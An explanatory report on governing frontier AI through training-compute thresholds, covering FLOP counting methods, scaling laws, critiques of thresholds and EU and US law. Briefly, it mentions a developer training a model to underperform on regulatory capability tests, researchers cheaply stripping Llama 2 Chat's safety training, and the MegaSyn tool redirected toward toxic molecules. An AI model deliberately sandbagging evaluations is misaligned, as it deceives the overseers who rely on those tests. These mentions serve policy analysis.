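# Compute-based measures for governing frontier AI, and how to rank them

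## Computing power and how a training run is measured

Compute-based measures are rules that use computing power, or "compute", to govern the most capable AI models. Some set an amount of compute above which a developer's legal duties begin. Others require developers to report large training runs, require cloud and chip suppliers to check who their biggest customers are, or limit the compute used for training or research. Most require measuring the compute that went into a model, which is less simple than it looks in a statute.

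Lawmakers and companies call the models at issue frontier models. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use. Under this definition, a model loses the label as more capable ones come into use, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary model by the end of 2026. Laws need a more stable criterion, so the European Union, California and New York tie the label to the compute used in training.

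### What happens in a training run

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure, called the architecture. Training sets the parameters. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are pieces of a few characters each. The model predicts the next token, the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Developers call this stage pre-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes a second stage, post-training, in which the developer tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely.

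A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps in a training run, whereas a chip's speed is the number it can do per second, written FLOP/s. The two abbreviations are easy to confuse. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a single A100 would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the total at which the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models begin.

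### Two ways to count

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published an outside study that is also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). The study sets out two methods for measuring training compute.

The parameter-based method starts from the model's design. Passing one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

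training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

The third term, utilisation, accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data or for other chips. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models.

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to try either method. Labs usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is an exception. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

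6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Llama Team report exactly this total. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers tend to calculate their published totals with the same formula. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls the formula the standard approximation and applies it to more than a dozen open models. For OpenAI's older GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

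Calculating from the hardware is a more independent check. Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips, and NVIDIA lists the H100's peak at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 chips with a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s each perform about 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP every second. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about six million seconds, or 70 days. The Llama Team measured utilisation of 38% to 43%, so 40% is realistic.

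In its description of the model, Meta reports 30.84 million chip-hours of training, or 78 days on 16,384 chips. At 40% of peak, those hours imply about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more than the formula gives. Part of the excess arises because the formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in a passage. This step takes more computation as the passage gets longer. A detailed count by Erben and colleagues that includes attention comes to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which closes a little under half of the gap. The rest could come from restarts after hardware failures, slower phases or post-training.

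A 16% gap is small by the standards of the field. Across 23 models for which both counts were possible, Erben and colleagues found an average difference of about 1.4 times. They would have developers report both figures and let the regulator use a mean of the two. (The body of the study has the geometric mean and the annex the harmonic mean, but for a gap of 1.4 times the results differ by under 2%.)

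A regulator who had to choose one method would prefer the hardware count, because a cloud supplier can help check it and the developer need not disclose its architecture or dataset size, which are closely guarded. However, the hardware count includes everything the chips did in a single total. If a rule counts some techniques and exempts others, only the parameter-based method can separate them. A developer can also calculate the parameter-based figure precisely from its plan before training starts.

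### What is hard to count

Llama 3.1 405B is an easy case because it is a single model with a conventional design, trained mostly on text from the web. Two bodies have written rules for harder cases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, published seven principles in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute under the EU's AI Act.

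Numerical precision is the most mechanical difficulty. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so an analyst who assumes the wrong format gets a hardware-based compute estimate that is off by a factor of two. Both sets of rules count every operation equally, regardless of precision. That seems defensible for ordinary formats because, according to Erben and colleagues, a 32-bit model performs only marginally better than a 16-bit one trained with the same number of operations. Equal counting is harder to defend for experimental models with one-bit parameters, for which they suggest replacing the 6 in the formula with as little as 0.16. However, they derive that figure from energy use, not the number of operations.

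Sparse models use only some of their parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Estimates of training compute therefore usually count only the parameters active for a given token. A model with a trillion parameters that activates 50 billion per token is counted as a 50-billion-parameter model, which makes its estimated compute per token a twentieth of what its total size would suggest.

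Synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model has produced, makes it harder to say where a training run begins. Generating the data can take far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, or roughly 500 times as much for generation. Erben and colleagues would count that generation compute because the moves were useful mainly to the program being trained. They would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic text that any developer could reuse, because an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given text and because they did not want to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it.

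Developers try out many designs and abandon most of them, and both sets of rules exclude that work. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that the final model does not explicitly contain information from the discarded branches. This is a fair description of the model, though lessons from failed runs help to make the successful one cheaper. The exclusion also makes a model's training compute a poor guide to what its developer spends on research as a whole.

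The most disagreement is over whether to count fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training. They wrote that the research linking compute to performance concerned pre-training, and that later stages used little compute, usually around 1% of the pre-training total and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so the total would have to be re-measured each time. But they also acknowledged that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

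The point about size is weaker now. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Leaving this stage out would ignore much of what makes a current model useful or dangerous.

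The AI Act uses the broader measure, "cumulative" compute, which includes fine-tuning before release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* partly addresses the worry about endless re-measurement. It explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

### Where the industry's rules and the EU's part ways

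The two rulebooks agree on more than they dispute.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | All operations count equally | All operations count equally |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Excluded | Excluded |
| Discarded branches and failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded |
| Generating synthetic data | No principle | Counts unless the data is publicly accessible |
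| Models built from other models | Count as one model if trained further together | Compute behind merged or reused parameters counts |
| Permitted imprecision | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | Estimate accurate to within 30% |

The largest substantive difference is in how synthetic data is counted. The European Commission includes the compute used to generate it, even for samples the developer discards. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Oddly, this means two developers could train identical models on identical text and report different totals, because one used a public dataset and the other generated the same text privately.

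The Commission is more lenient about distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small model's total. A distilled model can therefore gain considerable ability from a very large training run and still have a modest total.

The Commission counts compute for combined models more strictly than the Joint Research Centre's outside experts do. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, though they concede that a developer could hide compute this way. Under the Commission's wording, the total would be 10^26 FLOP. Counting all ten models prevents this but probably overstates what the combined model can do, since joining models tends to add less capability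 than their combined training compute would suggest.

The two tolerances are not directly comparable. The Forum's 5% covers small operations that a developer may leave out of the formula, whereas the Commission's 30% applies to the whole estimate, which the developer may have to make before training ends. The 30% margin is generous near a legal threshold. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still have met the Commission's accuracy standard.

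Two of the Forum's other principles limit what a developer must report. Under the first, a product that combines separately trained models, such as a chat model and a safety filter, is a system, and each model's training compute is counted separately. Under the second, if several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer would have to report only the best one in a given period, such as every six months. Developers would clearly benefit from the second rule, though a regulator with few staff might welcome it too.

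### How compute relates to capability

Regulators care about operations because of scaling laws, which are regular relationships between training compute and a model's loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The Llama Team trained small models on budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP, fitted a curve, and extended it to a budget nearly 4,000 times larger, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At that budget the curve gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta used. Scaling laws forecast loss well, and they forecast average performance across many tasks fairly well. But compute is an unreliable predictor of any single skill, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge.

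Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better data, architectures and training methods raise it, so the same ability takes fewer operations each year. IT之家 reported that on December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Some improvements bring large gains only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might save about 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP and make a run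 of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

Inference compute is the compute a model uses to answer. Inference needs only the forward pass, so each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10^11 FLOP for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, a model's total inference compute exceeds its training compute only after it has processed more than three times as many tokens in use as in training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, use far more compute per answer and often give better answers as a result. Inference does not change the model's parameters, and ordinary use after release does not add to its training compute.

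## The argument for regulating through compute

The case for regulating through compute is indirect. Operations are not harmful in themselves, so a rule that counts them needs some reason to think that the count tracks something that matters. The usual argument has five premises:

1. Governments can detect, withhold and count large amounts of compute, and few companies supply it.
2. More training compute tends to bring more general capability.
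3. More general capability tends to bring more risk of large-scale harm.
4. Developers can estimate training compute before a run, and outsiders can check the figure.
5. No other early signal does all of this as well.

If the premises hold, training compute is a good first filter, meaning a test that selects models for closer examination but does not determine whether they are safe.

Most of the support for regulating through compute comes from three works. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments can regulate chips. Heim and Koessler (2024) list six features that make training compute suitable for regulation: it tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to reduce without losing capability, is known before training, can be checked by outsiders and rises with a developer's resources. *The Role of Compute Thresholds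 for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same six. Lennart Heim co-wrote both 2024 papers, so their agreement is not independent support.

### Chips compared with data, algorithms and people

Chips are easier to regulate than data, algorithms or skilled people. They are physical objects, and officials can count them and look up their speed. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, which makes it hard to hide. A chip that is busy with one customer's work cannot do another's, so whoever holds it can turn a customer away. Data and algorithms are information, and anyone who has a copy can make another. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Skilled people have rights that limit how far a state can control them, and their talent is hard to measure.

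The supply chain is narrow as well. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips, and NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-center GPU designs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. They rate the ingredients of AI, and the finished model, as follows:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
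|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability (how easily others can be kept from using it) | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgments, not measurements. The last column matters for the rest of this report because a trained model is a file, and people who have the file can change it. Meta published the parameters of Llama 2 Chat, and researchers then removed the model's safety training with $200 and one GPU. Controlling chips mostly limits who can make a frontier model, and does much less to limit what people do with one once its parameters are public.

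A government that finds a data center still may not know what runs inside it. Most data centers host many kinds of work, so to learn about a particular training run, the government needs the owner or developer to report it.

The bigger worry is that this premise is becoming less true. Better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given ability, a dollar buys more operations every year, and developers may learn to spread one run across many smaller sites. Export controls have already led to chip smuggling, and they give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues concede all of this. They reply that although a fixed level of ability takes less compute over time, reaching the frontier takes more, so the makers of the most capable models stay few and visible. Their argument holds only as long as more compute keeps producing more capable models.

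### How well compute still predicts capability

Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability, and capability tracks risk. Scaling laws make the first link strong, but the second is looser. Pistillo and colleagues recount that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance jumped only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring rather than sudden changes in the models. Either way, a regulator who knew only the compute could not have predicted when the ability to do arithmetic would appear.

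Hooker (2024) makes the fullest case against this premise in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributes such gains to better data, instruction tuning and other techniques that add few training operations. She also observes that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. She concludes that thresholds as currently implemented will probably fail to reduce risk.

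Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count rather than compute. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as many operations as a large one trained on little. Heim and Koessler reply instead that she neglects the limited function a threshold should have. A threshold can work as a filter if the most capable general models fall above it, even if some small models beat larger ones.

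Later data seem to support Hooker's view of models in general, but also the case for thresholds at the frontier, where they are meant to apply. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Across all the models, training compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even after allowing for developer and release date, some models turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as others. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. That figure is less solid than it sounds, because it comes from breaking down the scores of only two models, Llama 2 70B, the best in the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

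A regulator might care less about average performance than about how capable a model could get with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated this ceiling from thousands of models, defining it as the score that 98% of models with a given pre-training compute stay at or below. On four of six benchmarks, a ceiling fitted to older models still held for the next generation, with a coverage error within two percentage points. On difficult mathematics, the ceiling kept rising at the same compute. Models with similar compute also scored very differently, which makes it hard to predict a particular model's ability. But a compute filter depends more on the ceiling, because the ceiling limits what a model under the threshold can do. The rising ceiling in mathematics is therefore worrying. Post-training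 improves mathematics scores a lot, and measures of pre-training compute don't include it.

GPT-4.5 soon lost its lead to GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. It expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, since OpenAI would eventually learn to apply the methods at full scale. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude releases took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that one leading developer continued to substitute efficiency for scale.

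Other evidence also suggests that the pace of AI progress can diverge from the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models have improved roughly two to three times as fast as others, though the cause could be reinforcement learning, inference compute or both. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length and training compute had both grown three- to fourfold a year, but in 2024 and 2025 task length grew faster without a matching acceleration in compute. METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute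 as the reason.

Among models of the same generation, more compute still goes with a higher ceiling on capability, so a narrower premise still holds. But capability also rises from year to year for reasons other than compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that it would keep rising even if training compute stopped growing. Even the narrower premise rests on incomplete data. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) leaves out many of the top performers, including OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, because no compute estimate was available for them.

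### From capability to harm

Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models could do more harm for two reasons. First, many skills can be used for good or ill. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help attackers as well as defenders. Second, people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure can do more harm.

Some kinds of failure, however, become less likely as models become more accurate and harder to trick, and Heim and Koessler admit that they have no data to show whether this effect is larger than the opposite one. Much of the risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to cause harm, how skilled they are, whether AI helps attack more than defense, and how well institutions cope. Hooker adds that two models with the same training compute get the same rating even if only one of them has had safety training.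 Koessler and colleagues argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that capability is already an imperfect proxy for risk and compute is a worse one, so compute should not be a direct input to high-stakes decisions.

The premise that risk rises with capability has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has measured how the risk of catastrophe changes with capability, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Still, a filter requires only the weaker claim that the worst harms from general-purpose AI are more likely to come from the most capable models than from the rest. Hooker's example does little to undermine that claim, because both of her models would deserve examination, and a regulator would find out which one had been made safer by examining them.

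### Early estimates, outside checks and the alternatives

A developer can calculate a training run's compute from its plan, so a regulator can learn about a model before it is trained and ask for better security during training. After the run, cloud companies can check its total compute against the chip-hours they billed.

Compute also indicates whether a developer can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing cost of a run is about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. Those figures are optimistic, since at the $1.80 per H100-hour that Heim and Koessler assume and the 40% utilization that Meta achieved, 10^25 FLOP would cost closer to $13 million. Most university groups could not afford either amount, although falling prices will bring more developers over any fixed threshold.

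Outside checks are easier to evade than this suggests. Pistillo and colleagues mention that developers might split up their computing or outsource part of it to stay under a threshold, and that data centers might move to countries with weaker rules. A developer that owns its chips has no supplier to confirm its figures. The premise that outsiders can check is true, but somebody first has to require the records.

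Regulators could instead test what a model can do. Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about, and both Heim and Koessler and Pistillo et al. want them used after the compute filter. But Pistillo et al. describe several weaknesses of these tests as a first signal. The tests can't be run until the model exists. Results shift with small changes in the prompt, and evaluators have no standard method. A good test can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger regulation. In-depth testing is also expensive, which is a reason to decide first which models need it.

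Other candidates have similar problems. The number of users is unknown before release. "Effective compute", which adjusts raw compute for better algorithms, has no agreed method of calculation. Hooker would replace the single fixed threshold with one that changes each year with the distribution of new models, and add an index that combines several measures of risk. The index might well identify dangerous models better than compute does. But any part of it that depends on performance can't be measured until a model is trained, so the index would give poor early warning, though it would be a good second stage of assessment.

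The last premise is a comparison that could become false. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds partly because governments do not yet have agencies that can evaluate models well. It argues that merely requiring models to be registered has a practically negligible downside, but that restrictions on releasing them need careful cost-benefit analysis.

### Three models that a filter could miss

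Small specialized models are the simplest problem case, because training them takes far less compute than any threshold set for frontier models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. MegaSyn is a drug-discovery tool that normally avoids toxic molecules. When researchers had it search for the most toxic ones instead, it proposed tens of thousands of molecules in less than six hours, some of which were already known as biochemical agents.

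President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Hooker criticized this threshold because a model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without appearing more dangerous than its predecessors, and because a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, because the argument's premises are about *general* capability, whereas a specialized model's danger may come from its data and purpose. Sastry and colleagues accept that such models need other policies.

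The filter is more likely to work for a model trained on a larger model's outputs, a method called distillation. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's analysis, describes a "student" model that is nearly as capable as its "teacher" but takes less than 10^25 FLOP to train. The European Commission doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. If one company trained both models and the teacher crossed the threshold, the regulator already knows the company and can ask about the student. But if the student's developer only bought access to another company's teacher, the filter identifies the teacher's developer instead of the student's.

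In this case, EU law lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. But someone has to notice the student first, and its compute figure will not help them do so. Notice of the teacher still gives regulators some time, but perhaps not much. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* warns that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that can run on a personal computer.

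The hardest case is a model trained with modest compute but run with a very large amount of inference compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is given 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Those four tenfold increases are worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 tenfold increases in pre-training, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. That much training compute would exceed both the EU's threshold and the US order's threshold of 10^26, but the model's actual training compute is still 10^24 FLOP, which is below both.

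Ord's main caveat is that many techniques eventually stop helping, however much compute a user adds. He also thought this limit was rising quickly, since OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Cost also limits how much compute users can add. No company could afford to use 10,000 times as much on every question, but someone with one harmful goal might need only a few answers.

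Those answers could require little hardware. For example, training a model with 50 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, and generating a 1,000-token answer takes 10^14. An answer that uses ten thousand times as much compute takes 10^18 FLOP, or about 40 minutes on one H100 at 40% utilization. Real systems would take longer, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. Even so, a small group could easily get enough hardware to produce such answers, provided the model can make good use of the extra computation.

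The proposed fixes have drawbacks. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning, though he concedes that this would complicate the rule. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses having cloud companies flag any customer whose inference compute exceeds the model's training compute by some margin. This would be more intrusive, because the cloud company would have to learn something about what its customer was doing. It might catch an industrial operation, but it would miss the case just described, in which a small group has a few questions. At 10^18 FLOP per answer, a customer could ask for a million answers before matching the 10^24 FLOP used in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the literature is moving towards the view that training thresholds remain useful for pre-screening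 but are not enough on their own.

### What a compute figure can justify

All three examples are models below the compute threshold, where the argument is weakest. If the threshold selects a harmless model, the developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation, but a dangerous model that falls below it may not be examined at all. The premises support examining models above the threshold much more strongly than they support being less careful about those below it.

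Compute thresholds also support some duties better than others. Heim and Koessler propose that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and less final its consequences should be. Duties to tell a regulator about a planned training run and to evaluate the finished model both fit that description. A threshold could even trigger precautions, such as stronger protection against theft of the model, if the developer may drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. Other laws work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, although having that many users does not establish that a platform is harmful.

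The premises do not justify calling a model too dangerous to release because its training took 10^26 FLOP, or safe because it took 9 × 10^24. To judge either, a regulator would need to know what the model can do, which safeguards it has and who will use it. Many rules should not mention compute. Heim and Koessler give the examples of rules on discrimination in hiring, which depends on how an employer uses a model, and on copyright infringement, which can occur at any scale.

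### The costs of watching and controlling compute

Governments' ability to control compute does not make it wise for them to do so, and Sastry and colleagues are unusually frank about this for advocates of the approach. Records of who uses compute and for what can expose private information and trade secrets, and a government database of them would attract spies and thieves. A leak about a leading model's training compute would show rivals how much they must spend to match it. Customer checks that cover only the largest users today could slow down ordinary businesses as their use of compute grows.

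Their most serious concern is that regulating compute could concentrate power. A state that can cut off compute has power over a growing part of the economy, and it could use that power to suppress dissent or protect favored companies. Large companies might capture the regulator. Switches that disable chips remotely would also give hackers a new target.

These drawbacks vary greatly with the measure. A developer that notifies a regulator of one large run gives up some secrecy, but monitoring everyone's workloads or disabling chips remotely puts far more at risk. The strongest objection to the filter therefore creates a dilemma, because closing the gap that Ord describes would mean monitoring how people use models, which would intrude more on their privacy.

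Sastry and colleagues recommend safeguards that include judicial review, a review of every threshold at least once a year, and a focus on harms too large to compensate afterwards. Most importantly, they would exempt small-scale computing and ordinary chips. They estimate that AI chips for data centers made up only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so a rule confined to them would barely affect most people's computing. They acknowledge that as efficiency improves, hardware not covered by such a rule will be able to support more dangerous abilities, and they want society to use the most powerful models to prepare defenses before that happens.

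## Compute thresholds in law and what they decide

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. A law that sets one must also specify which operations count, whose operations they are, and what the developer must do once the total exceeds the threshold. Three US states now set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as an earlier federal order did, but the order and the state laws treat small companies quite differently.

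The compute threshold is also rarely the only criterion. The EU and the three states apply their thresholds only to general-purpose models. California's law covers a "foundation model", meaning one that is trained on a broad dataset, has general output, and can be adapted to many tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably fall outside that definition even if its training used 10^27 operations.

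### Compute, capability, risk and company size

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al.) distinguishes thresholds by what they measure and how they are used. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with such thresholds, for abilities such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. A company may proceed with a model that stays below the threshold, but must have the extra safeguards in place before proceeding with one above it.

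A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. US aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Nobody can estimate the risks of AI nearly that precisely, so Koessler and her co-authors want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose a company decides that its model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given cost by more than a certain number of percentage points. It would trace how the model could contribute to such an attack, work out how capable the model would have to be to exceed that limit, and set its capability threshold at that level. The company would then test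 for the capability, which is much easier than measuring the risk.

Laws also use tests of company size, such as annual revenue, to spare companies that could not easily afford to comply. These tests don't measure anything about the model, and a lawmaker who adds one is judging the cost of compliance rather than the danger.

### Why compute works only as a filter

A risk acceptance criterion is a condition under which an organization accepts a risk and goes ahead. Capability thresholds and risk thresholds can both serve as risk acceptance criteria. Koessler and her co-authors argue that compute thresholds cannot, because compute is too imprecise a proxy for risk. They would keep compute as an initial filter and base decisions to release a model or pause its development on the model's capabilities and, if risk estimates improve, on its estimated risk.

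Another reason not to base release decisions on compute would hold even if compute predicted capability perfectly. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold can add safeguards and then release it. Safeguards do not reduce the number of operations used in training, so if a finished model exceeded a compute threshold for release, the developer could do nothing to make it acceptable.

Current laws mostly follow this distinction. In the EU, crossing the compute threshold obliges a developer to evaluate its model and reduce the risks it finds, but does not prohibit release. The state laws use compute and revenue to determine which companies must publish a safety framework, and each company must describe in its framework the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks. This division is close to the one Koessler and her co-authors recommend, although each company chooses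 its own capability thresholds.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a model belongs to this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are assessed with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The compute figure is therefore evidence of capability, not the definition of systemic risk, and a developer may answer it with other evidence.

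The European Commission also uses a lower threshold, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes roughly that much compute. The threshold comes from guidelines that are not legally binding, and the Commission accepts that some models above it are not general-purpose and some below it are. Developers of general-purpose models must provide documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of open-source models lose their exemptions from the documentation rules above that level.

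The procedure is in the European Commission's *Article 52*, an official copy of the text as amended in July 2026. It works as follows:

1. The provider, which is usually the developer, notifies the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
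3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.

Since a developer can calculate compute from its training plan, the two weeks can start before training does. A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its argument for an exception. They end when the provider learns that the Commission has accepted the argument, but if the Commission rejects it, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold. Even a developer that expects to get an exception would therefore be unwise to wait for the decision before starting its evaluations.

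The Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses criteria in an annex to the Act and can update them. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation, but only with new, objective reasons and after six months, which is a long time for a model that improves quickly or soon falls behind its rivals.

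All of this was in force in December 2026. The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the year's amendments postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission has begun to supervise companies. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

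Developers have extra time, until August 2, 2027, to comply for models that were already on the EU market when the duties began. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold but dates from 2024, so Meta's deadline for it has not yet passed.

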